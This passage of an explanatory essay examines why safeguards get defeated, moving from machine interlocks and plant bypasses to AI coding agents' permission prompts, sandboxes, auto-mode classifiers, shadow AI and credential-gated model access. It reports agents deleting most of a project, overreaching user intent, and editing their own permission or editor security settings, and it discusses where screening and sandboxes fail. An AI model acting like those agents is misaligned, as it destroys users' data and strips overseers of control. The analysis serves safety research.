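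A fall in overrides is not always an improvement, however. In 2012, Porto staff wrote their own reason for an override almost 60 per cent less often than in the previous two years. Ferreira and colleagues could not tell whether staff needed fewer overrides, had switched to the ready-made reasons, or were getting the same information from paper documents or other software. If staff were using those other sources, the access had only moved to where the hospital could not see it.

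### Time-limited bypasses in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries have automatic trips that shut down equipment when, for example, pressure gets too high. Technicians may need to bypass a trip to test or replace its sensor without stopping the plant. A well-designed bypass needs approval from an authorized person, another form of protection while the trip is off, an expiry time, and a log entry that the next shift will see.

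The expiry time matters because the danger grows with the length of the bypass. Suppose a plant needs a particular trip once every ten years on average, at an unpredictable time. If technicians bypass it for 8 hours a year, the chance that the plant will need it during those hours is about one in 11,000 a year. If they renew the bypass until it has lasted a month, the chance is about one in 120. If nobody ever removes it, the chance is about one in ten each year.

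Each renewal may look reasonable, since the part is still on order and nothing went wrong yesterday. Vaughan's normalisation of deviance could develop this way inside an official procedure. Requiring a more senior person to approve each renewal would make it harder to extend the bypass out of habit. It would also alert management to the missing part, which is the reason for the bypass.

An automatic expiry on a bypass needs an advance warning, because a trip that comes back on during a repair could shut down the plant needlessly. Automatic expiry could still have ended the long-standing bypass on Deepwater Horizon. Approval alone is not enough, since Chernobyl's emergency cooling stayed blocked for a long time despite approval.

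### What safety professionals favour

IFA asked its respondents which measures did most to prevent defeat. They could choose more than one.

| Measure | Share choosing it | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent safeguards | 72.4% | Motive or detection, depending on the design |
| Clear commitment by management | 66.9% | What the firm tolerates |
| Safeguards that are harder to defeat | 53.5% | Difficulty |
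| Tougher action by management | 48.8% | Consequences |
| More attention in safety instruction | 43.8% | Knowledge |
| Safeguards that are easier to work with | 41.5% | Motive |
| More attention in machine briefings | 36.8% | Knowledge |
| Machines that need less maintenance | 29.3% | Motive |

The most popular answer, intelligent safeguards (72.4 per cent), does not show whether respondents preferred making safeguards harder to defeat or easier to work with, because it covers both approaches. DGUV's examples are control systems that detect defeat and cameras that can tell people from machinery. A camera that avoids unnecessary stops reduces the motive for defeat, while a system that detects defeat does not.

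Their written comments suggest a different ranking. The measure for manufacturers they mentioned most often was removing the reasons for defeat, by making processes run without trouble and protection convenient to use. Operators might have ranked the options differently again, because they have to work with the safeguards all day.

These figures are all opinions and do not measure how well anything works. Better evidence would come from counting defeated safeguards on the same machines before and after a change, and on similar unchanged machines. Porto's logs allowed a before-and-after comparison for patient records, but without an unchanged group.

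Firms can address defeat when they buy machines, but many do not. In the survey, 56.3 per cent of respondents said their firms considered defeat when buying. The figure was 65.2 per cent for large firms and 34 per cent for small ones. Several respondents wanted manufacturers and buyers to talk more before a purchase, which would help designers learn about tasks they had overlooked.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

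Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to the regulation's corrected text. Machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before that date can stay on sale, so the new requirements will reach workshops gradually.

Manufacturers must design for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the instructions that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". They must eliminate hazards where they can, protect people from those that remain, and only then warn users about any risk that is left. A manufacturer that expects operators to reach past a guard therefore cannot rely on a warning in the manual.

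The requirements for guards are meant both to make defeat harder and to reduce the reasons for it. Guards must not be easy to bypass, but they must also obstruct the view of the work as little as possible and leave room for essential tasks. If part of an interlocking guard is missing or fails, the machine must stop or be unable to start. Where moving parts may jam despite precautions, the manufacturer must supply the protective devices and tools needed to clear them safely.

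Under the section on protection against corruption, connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not, which makes it tamper-evident.

This covers defeat by a technician who changes a setting. It may miss a spare actuator used at the door switch, because that changes neither the software nor the configuration, so a firm would still need plausibility checks or inspections to find it. The Regulation also requires the control system to keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years, but only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate compliance if a national authority makes a reasoned request, not for supervising workers.

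Details will depend partly on technical standards. IBF Solutions reported that EN 50742, a European standard on protection against corruption, had reached its final vote.

The rules for intelligent safeguards are less settled, though a camera that fails to recognise a person could be more dangerous than a guard door that operators dislike. In 2026, the EU removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that this leaves workers without equivalent protection in the meantime. The Regulation already requires some self-learning safety systems to keep data on their safety decisions for a year, but that does not close the wider gap.

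### Stronger locks or less motive?

An operator usually has to defeat a lock only once but benefits every shift. In the German cases, setting up the defeat took 12 minutes on average. The table compares that with a hypothetical lock that takes eight hours to defeat, both on the original saw and on the redesigned one, which has fewer and shorter jams.

| Design | Gain per shift | Time to set up defeat | Shifts to recover that time | Net gain in the first year |
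|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original saw | 23 minutes | 12 minutes | 1 | 85 hours |
| Stronger lock only | 23 minutes | 8 hours | 21 | 78 hours |
| Less motive only | 2.5 minutes | 12 minutes | 5 | 9 hours |
| Both | 2.5 minutes | 8 hours | 192 | 1 hour |

The stronger lock delays the reward for defeating the interlock by about a month but removes less than a tenth of it over the year. Redesigning the saw removes most of the reward, although an operator could still defeat the interlock in 12 minutes. The two measures work best together, because the eight hours of effort needed to defeat the stronger lock is much more discouraging when the gain is small.

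If a check forced the operator to undo and repeat the defeat every shift, he would spend about 18 hours a year on it, at five minutes a shift. That is twice the time he gains from the defeat on the redesigned saw, but still far less than he gains on the original one.

Operators do not make calculations like this, and they may fear injury or dismissal more than they value a few minutes. Some also defeat guards to see the work, a benefit that is hard to measure in minutes. But the calculation does explain why a strong lock on an annoying machine may last only until someone finds time to defeat it. A strong lock can also encourage a cruder and more dangerous defeat, such as removing all the guarding.

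The case for locks is stronger where designers cannot remove the motive for defeating a control. A boiler crew that wanted more steam than the boiler could safely hold would have gained from overloading the safety valve even if the valve had been convenient to use. The owner of a diesel truck may want more power even if the emission controls never break down. In both cases other people bear much of the risk, so society has good reason to limit the owner's or operator's choice. A severe hazard can also justify a lock when the temptation is weak, because a single defeat may kill someone.

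Locks are least suitable where people regularly have a good reason to get past them. A doctor who ordered a test needs the result, and a machinist has to see the tool he is setting. A stronger lock would either stop necessary work or push them towards a workaround. Designers should give them an official way to do the job that is at least as quick as the workaround.

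## Why do users switch off the permission prompts of AI agents?

AI coding agents are programs in which an AI model writes and tests software by itself, editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Because they usually have the same access to files as the user, most agents ask for approval before they act. These permission prompts are one of the main safeguards, but the agents' makers provide an official way to turn them off, which is quicker than any workaround.

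### How a coding agent asks

Suppose a user tells an agent to fix a bug. The model chooses a step, such as running a test, and the program around the model carries it out. Before a step that could do damage, the program can stop, show the user the command and ask for approval. If the user approves, the program runs the command and the model chooses the next step. A session can involve hundreds of steps, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the harm agents do to files.

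Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a typical example. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes it, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file or running most commands. The user has three basic choices:

- approve the one action
- approve a class of actions, such as all file edits in the project or every use of a particular command
- turn on auto-approval, so that the agent stops asking

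In Claude Code, full auto-approval is called bypass mode. Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which a second AI model screens risky actions instead of the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The program enforces permission rules, so the model cannot simply ignore them. Instructions in ordinary language are weaker. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports of a model ignoring a user's instruction, and 28 of an instruction dropping out of the model's working memory during a long session.

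### When does auto-approval count as defeat?

A freelancer who turns on auto-approval for her own project is doing something closer to an override. She has not defeated the control, because she has authority over the project and the maker designed the setting for this use. She was also warned, since the command that starts Claude Code without prompts has the word "dangerously" in its name.

Switching off the prompts counts as defeating a safety control when someone with authority over the work has forbidden it. An employee who runs the agent in bypass mode although the company requires prompts is like an operator who tapes over a door switch. The freelancer's case also changes if the agent can reach a client's customer records, because she can accept a risk to her own files but not to other people's.

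Broad approvals are harder to classify because a user can leave the prompts on but save a rule that allows nearly every command. A manager who checked only whether prompts were on would miss this, just as an inspector who tested only a door's interlock would miss a gap beside the door.

People normally stop overriding a safety control when the job that required it ends, but users often leave auto-approval on. Anthropic reports that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which means those users turn the prompts off before they begin work rather than halfway through a tedious task.

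### How often users say yes

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the same article. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent.

A high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading the requests. If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they pay attention to some requests. But a user may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way.

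Users' saved settings are stronger evidence that they want fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Many of these rules allow any command or nearly any. The published figures for such broad rules are 5 and 43 per cent, but these could be shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. The share of all users with a broad rule is therefore either about a half or about a quarter. Separately, 62 per cent had used bypass mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

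Auto-approval also increases with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users fully auto-approved about 20 per cent of their sessions, while users with experience of about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to a change in method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

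That may be right, but interrupting, unlike approving, works only if the user notices in time, and a deletion can finish before anyone reads about it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, adds that some of the increase may come from users applying settings they had always wanted. The comparison may also exaggerate how much individuals change, because people who dislike handing work to an agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

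### An invented example: a hundred prompts a day

Suppose a user gets 100 prompts a day, and one requested action in 2,000 would do real harm. On average the user meets a harmful request every 20 working days. The gaps are uneven:

| Period | Prompts | Chance that none is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 100 | 95% |
| One working week | 500 | 78% |
| Twenty working days | 2,000 | 37% |

A user who approves everything makes the right choice 99.95 per cent of the time. On most days no request needs to be refused, so reading the prompts carefully takes longer than approving them unread and gives the same result. The user may also not notice a mistaken approval if it damages a file that nobody opens for a month.

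Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes 15 seconds and clicking by reflex takes two. Reading all 100 then takes an extra 22 minutes a day, or about 7.2 hours for each harmful request the user meets. That is a poor use of time if the typical harm takes an hour to repair, but worthwhile if it destroys the only copy of a year's work or exposes somebody else's data. The prompts for minor and serious harms look much the same.

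The saw operator weighed a similar trade-off when his saw jammed, but his interlock stopped the blade even when he wasn't paying attention. A permission prompt protects people only if the user reads it. The agent also pauses until someone answers, so a user who goes to lunch may come back an hour later to find it still waiting for permission to run a test.

### What practitioners say about their own habits

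In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. They put the questions about permissions only to the 107 survey respondents who had noticed an agent asking for permission.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike.

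Interviewees repeatedly mentioned time pressure. One objected that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Another said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they decided to read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. Users cut back on other checks too. In the survey, 42.1 per cent said they sometimes skimmed or skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, and 40.2 per cent said they sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring. Answering prompts presumably uses up the same compliance budget as reviewing the finished code.

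About three-quarters of respondents said they checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention if users can tell from a request that it is dangerous.

The participants were volunteers recruited through professional contacts, social media and referrals, so the sample may overrepresent people in the profession with strong views on permissions. The answers are also self-reported, and few people like to admit that they don't read what they approve, so the true figures for carelessness are probably higher.

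Salerno and colleagues conclude that when a product learns from past choices, repeated approvals are poor evidence that the user wants the agent to do the same thing unasked in future. Someone who has clicked "allow" 200 times may have been tired or in a hurry.

### Do people catch the dangerous command?

Anthropic reported an experiment that tested what people do, which is more informative than what they say. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

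Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated screening used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped six that the screening had allowed, which left 110 commands, about one in ten, that neither stopped.

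Applied to the invented user, who meets a harmful request every 20 working days, those rates would mean:

| Who checks | Harmful requests caught | One gets through every |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, with auto-approval on | 0% | 20 working days |
| A person who has already answered 50 prompts | 5% | 21 working days |
| A person with the testers' average record | 13.6% | 23 working days |
| Automated screening | 89% | 182 working days |

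For someone who has already answered 50 prompts, turning them off shortens the interval only from 21 days to 20 and saves all the clicking. By then, habit has already removed most of the protection, which makes the decision easier to understand. The prompts are still valuable to users who read them.

The experiment probably makes people look less careful than they are in their own work. The testers were paid to work in an environment set up for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that the organisers had made everything safe. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the figures to justify a new default that lets its agent work for longer without stopping. The decline within a session is harder to attribute to the artificial conditions, because they were the same for all the testers.

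### What the 290 reports show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. The reports came from:

- issue pages on GitHub, a site where developers share code (205)
- social media (31)
- product forums (25)
- blog posts (18)
- the US National Vulnerability Database (11)

The reports covered 13 agents, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

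Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these the user had auto-approved the action, and in 31 the prompt had not included enough information to judge it (at least six reports involved both). The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the surrounding program to 218. So the user's approval was usually one of several causes, and something else had often gone wrong before there was anything to approve.

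Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome, 40 per cent involved data that nobody could fully recover. In one case, a user switched off delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

The reports cannot show how often agents do harm, because people don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong. People are also more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, and an agent with a busy public issue page will get more reports than one without.

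The reports also don't show whether auto-approval raises the risk of harm. It appears in 28 per cent of them, close to the 25 per cent of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The reports cover many products over two years, 83 of them involve no demonstrated harm, and some may not mention which setting was in use. A proper comparison would measure the rate of harm in similar sessions with and without prompts.

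Anthropic has compared manual approval with automated screening, which it calls auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may be working on more sensitive systems. An AI model also graded the sessions. The figures are therefore encouraging for auto mode but do not prove that it is safer.

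### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files an agent can touch and which internet addresses it can reach, so the agent can work freely within those limits and has to ask permission only to go outside them. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use. It warned that a sandbox needs both limits, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send private files elsewhere, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox.

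For the hypothetical user, an 84 per cent cut reduces 100 prompts a day to 16. If all the removed prompts were harmless, one in 320 of the remaining prompts is harmful, up from one in 2,000. Reading every prompt properly then takes about 70 minutes per harmful request instead of 7.2 hours, which makes careful reading much more worthwhile.

Some of the prompts that a sandbox removes would have been for harmful actions inside it, where the agent can still ruin the project it is working on. The sandbox can also be too strict. Zhong and colleagues counted 41 reports in which it did not suit the work, for example because it blocked a project's tests. Many agents respond to a blocked command by offering to run it again outside the sandbox, and repeated offers lead users to turn the sandbox off. Users of an overly strict sandbox have the same incentive to defeat it as a machinist has to defeat a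 guard that jams the work.

A sandbox can also leave some of an agent's tools unrestricted. According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, Claude Code's basic sandbox restricts shell commands but not the agent's built-in file tools, which need stronger isolation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company prefers such fixed limits to relying on prompts alone, but had to revise its designs after failures at their boundaries. The 84 per cent figure also comes from Anthropic's own staff, who may be better than most people at setting up a sandbox.

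### Saved rules

Users can save a rule that approves a repeated action, so they don't have to approve it each time. A rule that lets the agent run a code formatter, for instance, removes many prompts at little risk.

A rule usually matches the wording of a command, but the same wording can have different effects at different times. Zhong and colleagues attributed 52 reports to filters that judged a command's text instead of its effect. A rule that forbids one command may also fail to stop the agent from getting the same result with another.

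Tired users also write overly broad rules, as the figures on saved settings show. Writing rules calmly in advance may not help much. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than action-by-action approval or automated review. Most of the overreach went ahead because a person explicitly approved it.

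### Prompts that show effects

A prompt usually shows a command, and the user may not be able to tell from it what the command will do. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that lets users review the effects of commands instead. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and lists the files the agent has added, altered or deleted. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

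YoloFS was tested with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, the agent didn't prevent the damage in any of the tasks, though in one it detected something suspicious and asked the user. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it treated the damage as a normal result, but the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced user interventions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and the agent succeeded about as often.

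A computer program answered the prompts in these tests, so the tests do not show that people read a list of changed files more carefully than a command. The projects also had no more than 41 lines of code. After a long session, the list might include hundreds of files, and a user in a hurry could accept them all with one click. In the three missed cases, the changes looked normal to the agent, and they may look normal to its user too. YoloFS also covers only files, so it cannot undo a message the agent has already sent.

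### Automated screening

Claude Code's auto mode allows harmless actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, and sends the rest to a classifier, an AI model that decides which to block. Anthropic explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one then reconsiders those. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over.

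Fatigue does not affect screening, and in the company's tests it mistakenly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. At 100 actions a day, that is about two false alarms a week, and the agent can usually continue its work after a second attempt.

In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full system let 17 per cent (about nine) through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In the cases it let through, the classifier had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to tidy up some work may not have agreed to lose the earlier versions, and is better placed than any classifier to know that.

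If screening missed 17 per cent of harmful actions, the hypothetical user would experience one about every 118 working days. A careful reader who caught 95 per cent would experience one every 400. Anthropic accepts that screening is arguably less safe for someone who reviews every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Two outside firms tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, wrote artificial attacks, and the Anthropic article reports that the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 per cent after improvements. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the agent through material it read, and none succeeded. That is weaker evidence for the screening than it seems, because the company's latest models resisted all but 0.09 per cent of such attempts without any screening.

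### Locking the agent's own permission file

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that lists its permissions, and so remove its own limits without anyone deciding that it should. Zhong and colleagues cite three reports of agents with free access to a project changing the security settings of the user's code editor.

In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier blocks changes to the agent's own permission settings by default. Anthropic's documentation also describes protected locations where the agent nearly always needs approval to write. The main exception is bypass mode, which skips these prompts too, so the protection is missing when the user is least likely to be watching. Rules that forbid an action outright still apply in that mode. YoloFS goes further because the operating system accepts changes to the rules only from the user, not the agent.

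People seldom need an agent to rewrite its own permissions, so they have little reason to defeat a lock that prevents it. Like the lock-up valve on a locomotive, the lock doesn't interfere with normal operation. But it restrains only the agent, so a user who is tired of answering prompts can still open the permissions file and turn them off.

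## How well do restrictions on who may use an AI system hold?

Some restrictions limit who may use an AI system or its more dangerous abilities, rather than what an AI agent does for its user, as a permission prompt does. Employers block tools on office computers, AI companies check their users' identities and ages, and some developers of downloadable models try to build in safeguards that nobody can remove. Many surveys ask office workers whether they get around restrictions, but there is much less evidence about anyone else.

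### Employers' blocks

An employer can block a chatbot on its own computers, but workers can still use it on their phones. Security specialists call the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval "shadow AI". Shadow AI caused by a block is a form of displacement.

In May 2026 the software company Zapier surveyed 1,005 US workers at firms with at least 500 employees. According to Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI*, 26 per cent said they had used a personal device or account to reach AI tools that their employer restricted or blocked, and 24 per cent said they had tried other workarounds. The article claims that half of workers have ignored their employer's restrictions, apparently by adding the two figures. That total is correct only if nobody did both. If everyone in the smaller group was also in the larger one, the share would be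 26 per cent.

Zapier asked people who used personal AI accounts for work why they did so:

- 53 per cent preferred the interface or experience of their own tools
- 43 per cent wanted to keep their use of AI private from their employer
- 39 per cent found it too difficult or slow to get a tool from their employer
- 35 per cent used AI too rarely to see the need for a work account
- 33 per cent said their employer's tools did not fit their needs

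These are reasons for having a personal account, which is not quite the same as getting past a block. But every respondent's company already paid for AI tools, so a complete lack of official tools cannot explain the 26 per cent.

The wish for privacy is harder to address than a slow approval process, because a better company account would not satisfy it. The Australian government's guidance *Manage unapproved AI use* says that people may see using AI as cheating, or fear that colleagues will think them lazy or less capable. It also describes shadow AI as a sign of unmet need, time pressure or curiosity.

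### A British survey with lower figures

The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 25,000 UK workers between 7 May and 10 June 2026, according to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. That is well under half of Zapier's figure, even though Deloitte's includes tools that employers had not banned.

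The results differ partly because the surveys questioned different groups. Deloitte's sample includes the 37 per cent of workers who had never used AI at work. Among workers who had used it, the share using banned or disapproved tools could be up to about 16 per cent. Zapier questioned only people at large firms with paid AI tools, who probably use AI more and may face more rules about it.

ITPro's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* reports that 31 per cent of respondents to the same Deloitte survey were using AI without their employer's knowledge. TechRadar's *I’ve just done about 2 weeks' work in an hour* clarifies that this is a share of AI users, so it amounts to about a fifth of all workers. Some of them may not have broken any rule, because their employer may never have mentioned AI.

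Deloitte's respondents also had reasons to keep quiet about using AI. Nearly a quarter thought using it at work carried a stigma. Almost two-thirds of those who used it every week feared that managers would think it could do their job, according to Gameblog's *Selon Deloitte, les employés britanniques déboursent près de 1 milliard de livres*. AI users said they saved an average of 70 minutes a week, and most of that time went into more work for the same employer. A manager who benefits from the extra work may have little reason to ask how it was done, like a foreman who benefits from a defeated interlock.

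### How much weight the surveys can bear

Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71 per cent of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, but Microsoft sells the kind of tools that employers approve. Infor.pl's *Pracownicy nie rezygnują z AI nawet, gdy firma tego zakazuje* reports that 35 per cent of AI users surveyed in Poland by the security firms ESET and DAGMA said they would try to get around a block if their employer restricted their favourite tools. That question was hypothetical, and people who say they would defeat a block might not try.

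A vendor can get an alarming figure without falsifying anything, because it chooses the question, the sample and which answers to publish. Microsoft's figure was 71 per cent, but more than six months later only 63 per cent of UK workers told Deloitte they had ever used generative AI for work. The two surveys can't both be right about the whole workforce unless use fell sharply, which is very unlikely. Deloitte also has a commercial interest, because it advises companies on AI, but its sample is large and some of its figures are less dramatic.

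Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cited Microsoft's figure in September 2026 as a sign that shadow AI was widespread, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The NCSC's citation is not additional evidence for the figure.

Academic surveys are rarer. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are especially likely to affect, such as software development and accountancy. In late 2024, among workers whose employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided tools or training, about 40 per cent had used chatbots at work and about 7 per cent used them daily. These employers had not necessarily banned chatbots, so the figures measure use without employer support, not how many workers get around a block.

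| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapier | US workers at large firms with paid AI tools | Reached a restricted tool through a personal device or account | 26% |
| Deloitte | UK workers | Used a tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |
| Deloitte | UK workers | Used AI without their employer's knowledge | About 20% |
| Microsoft | UK employees | Used unapproved consumer AI tools | 71% |
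| ESET and DAGMA | Polish AI users who work at computers | Would try to get around a block | 35% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers whose employers did nothing about chatbots | Had used a chatbot at work | About 40% |

The surveys are good evidence that many people use AI without approval, but because their questions differ, they cannot show the exact share or whether it is rising.

Security firms can also track the movement of data instead of asking people about it. Claims Journal reports that Cyberhaven, which does this for hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees accessed AI through personal accounts. This method doesn't rely on people to admit what they do, although companies that pay for such monitoring may be unusual.

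### What a block achieves

Suppose 100 employees use an unapproved chatbot on the office network. When the employer blocks it, 60 of them stop using it and 40 switch to using it on their phones. The block has stopped 60 of the 100 employees, but it appears to have stopped all of them because the network log no longer shows any use.

Some employers cannot consistently stop their staff from using unapproved AI services. The security firm BlackFog commissioned a survey of 400 security managers in Britain and the United States in September 2026. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* reports that 54 per cent said they could block or restrict these services, while 32 per cent could detect their use but not consistently stop it.

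Nearly half of the managers said AI had exposed sensitive information at their organisation, and 77 per cent of those said an approved tool was involved. An employer who only controls which tools staff can open will therefore miss many of these exposures. The figures do not show that approved tools are more dangerous than unapproved ones, because approved tools probably get much of the use. BlackFog has a commercial interest in this finding, since it sells software that controls what data leaves a company.

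Employers can punish staff who break rules on AI use, but they need evidence. Gloucestershire Police dismissed a member of staff who had used AI in breach of the force's rules and used personal accounts to get around blocks on websites. An employment lawyer quoted by Claims Journal said employers often lack proof when someone uses a chatbot on their own phone. David Chismon of the NCSC said organisations could not hope to block every AI tool, and recommended talking openly with staff about the tools they want.

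An employer who replaces a block with a good official tool should expect more AI use overall, but will be able to see more of it. In the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 93 per cent of workers had used one and 28 per cent did so daily, though some of those firms may have had keener staff to begin with.

### Matching answers to verified users

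AI companies face a different problem, because they often cannot tell what a stranger wants an answer for. A question about how viruses infect cells could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that no filter can sort such requests by reading them, since anyone can invent a good reason for asking. He proposes checking the person as well as the content:

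1. The user asks a question, and a classifier assigns the model's answer to a category, such as ordinary content or advanced virology.
2. The system looks up which credentials that category requires. Most content requires none.
3. If the user has the credentials, the answer appears and the system keeps a record. If not, the system refuses and explains which credentials are needed.

In Wybitul's initial version, users would need an email address at a recognised institution and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it to get access to high-risk categories. When the classifier was unsure, the model would keep answering, but the system would log the exchange for later review. The system would refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

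An invented example shows what the proposal could gain. Suppose 10,000 people ask advanced virology questions, of whom 9,990 have good reasons and 10 do not. A filter that looks only at content has to treat similar questions alike, so it either refuses all 9,990 legitimate users or helps all 10 of the others. Now suppose that 90 per cent of the legitimate users can get credentials, and so can one of the 10. The system then turns away 999 legitimate users and helps one dangerous user.

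The 999 matter for security as well as fairness, because they might include students and independent researchers with an honest reason to borrow a colleague's account. Hospital staff borrow accounts when access rules do not fit their work. The check also does not stop a dangerous person who works at a laboratory.

False alarms would be common unless the classifier were very accurate. If another 990,000 people asked ordinary questions and the classifier misclassified 1 per cent of them, 9,900 people, about as many as the legitimate virology users, would be asked for credentials they had no reason to hold.

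Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model. During training, a small module would learn from examples of a risky subject, and a gate would open when the model needed that knowledge. The system would check the user's credentials whenever the gate opened. This would avoid relying on a separate, weaker model to judge a stronger one. The whole framework is conceptual, and Wybitul did not test it. He lists privacy, unequal access and false alarms among its drawbacks.

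### Restricted cyber tools and false accounts

AI companies began using access tiers for cyber security in 2026. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help the software's owners repair them or help a criminal break in. In February OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people and companies that verify their identity do security work that the ordinary service might restrict. In April Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and offered it through Project Glasswing to selected organisations, many of them responsible for widely used software.

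A scheme open to applicants can admit more honest defenders than a short list of chosen organisations, but someone can apply under a false or stolen identity. A short list is easier to supervise, but it leaves out small firms that also need to protect their software, and it depends on every member controlling its own staff and contractors.

The best-documented use of false accounts had a commercial motive. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so they could train their own models on its answers. Each account averaged nearly 700 exchanges. The companies compete with Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check its figures.

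These were ordinary accounts, not accounts in a restricted cyber tier, where checks are stricter. The case still shows that closing accounts one at a time does little to stop an organisation that can open thousands. Stricter checks make each account harder to get, which should matter most to someone who needs many. A criminal who needs only one may still go to the trouble.

### Age checks and parental controls

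Chatbot companies judge a user's age mainly by asking for it, estimating it from how the person uses the service, or requesting proof such as an identity document or a photograph of the user's face. Asking is the simplest method, but a child can easily get past it by lying.

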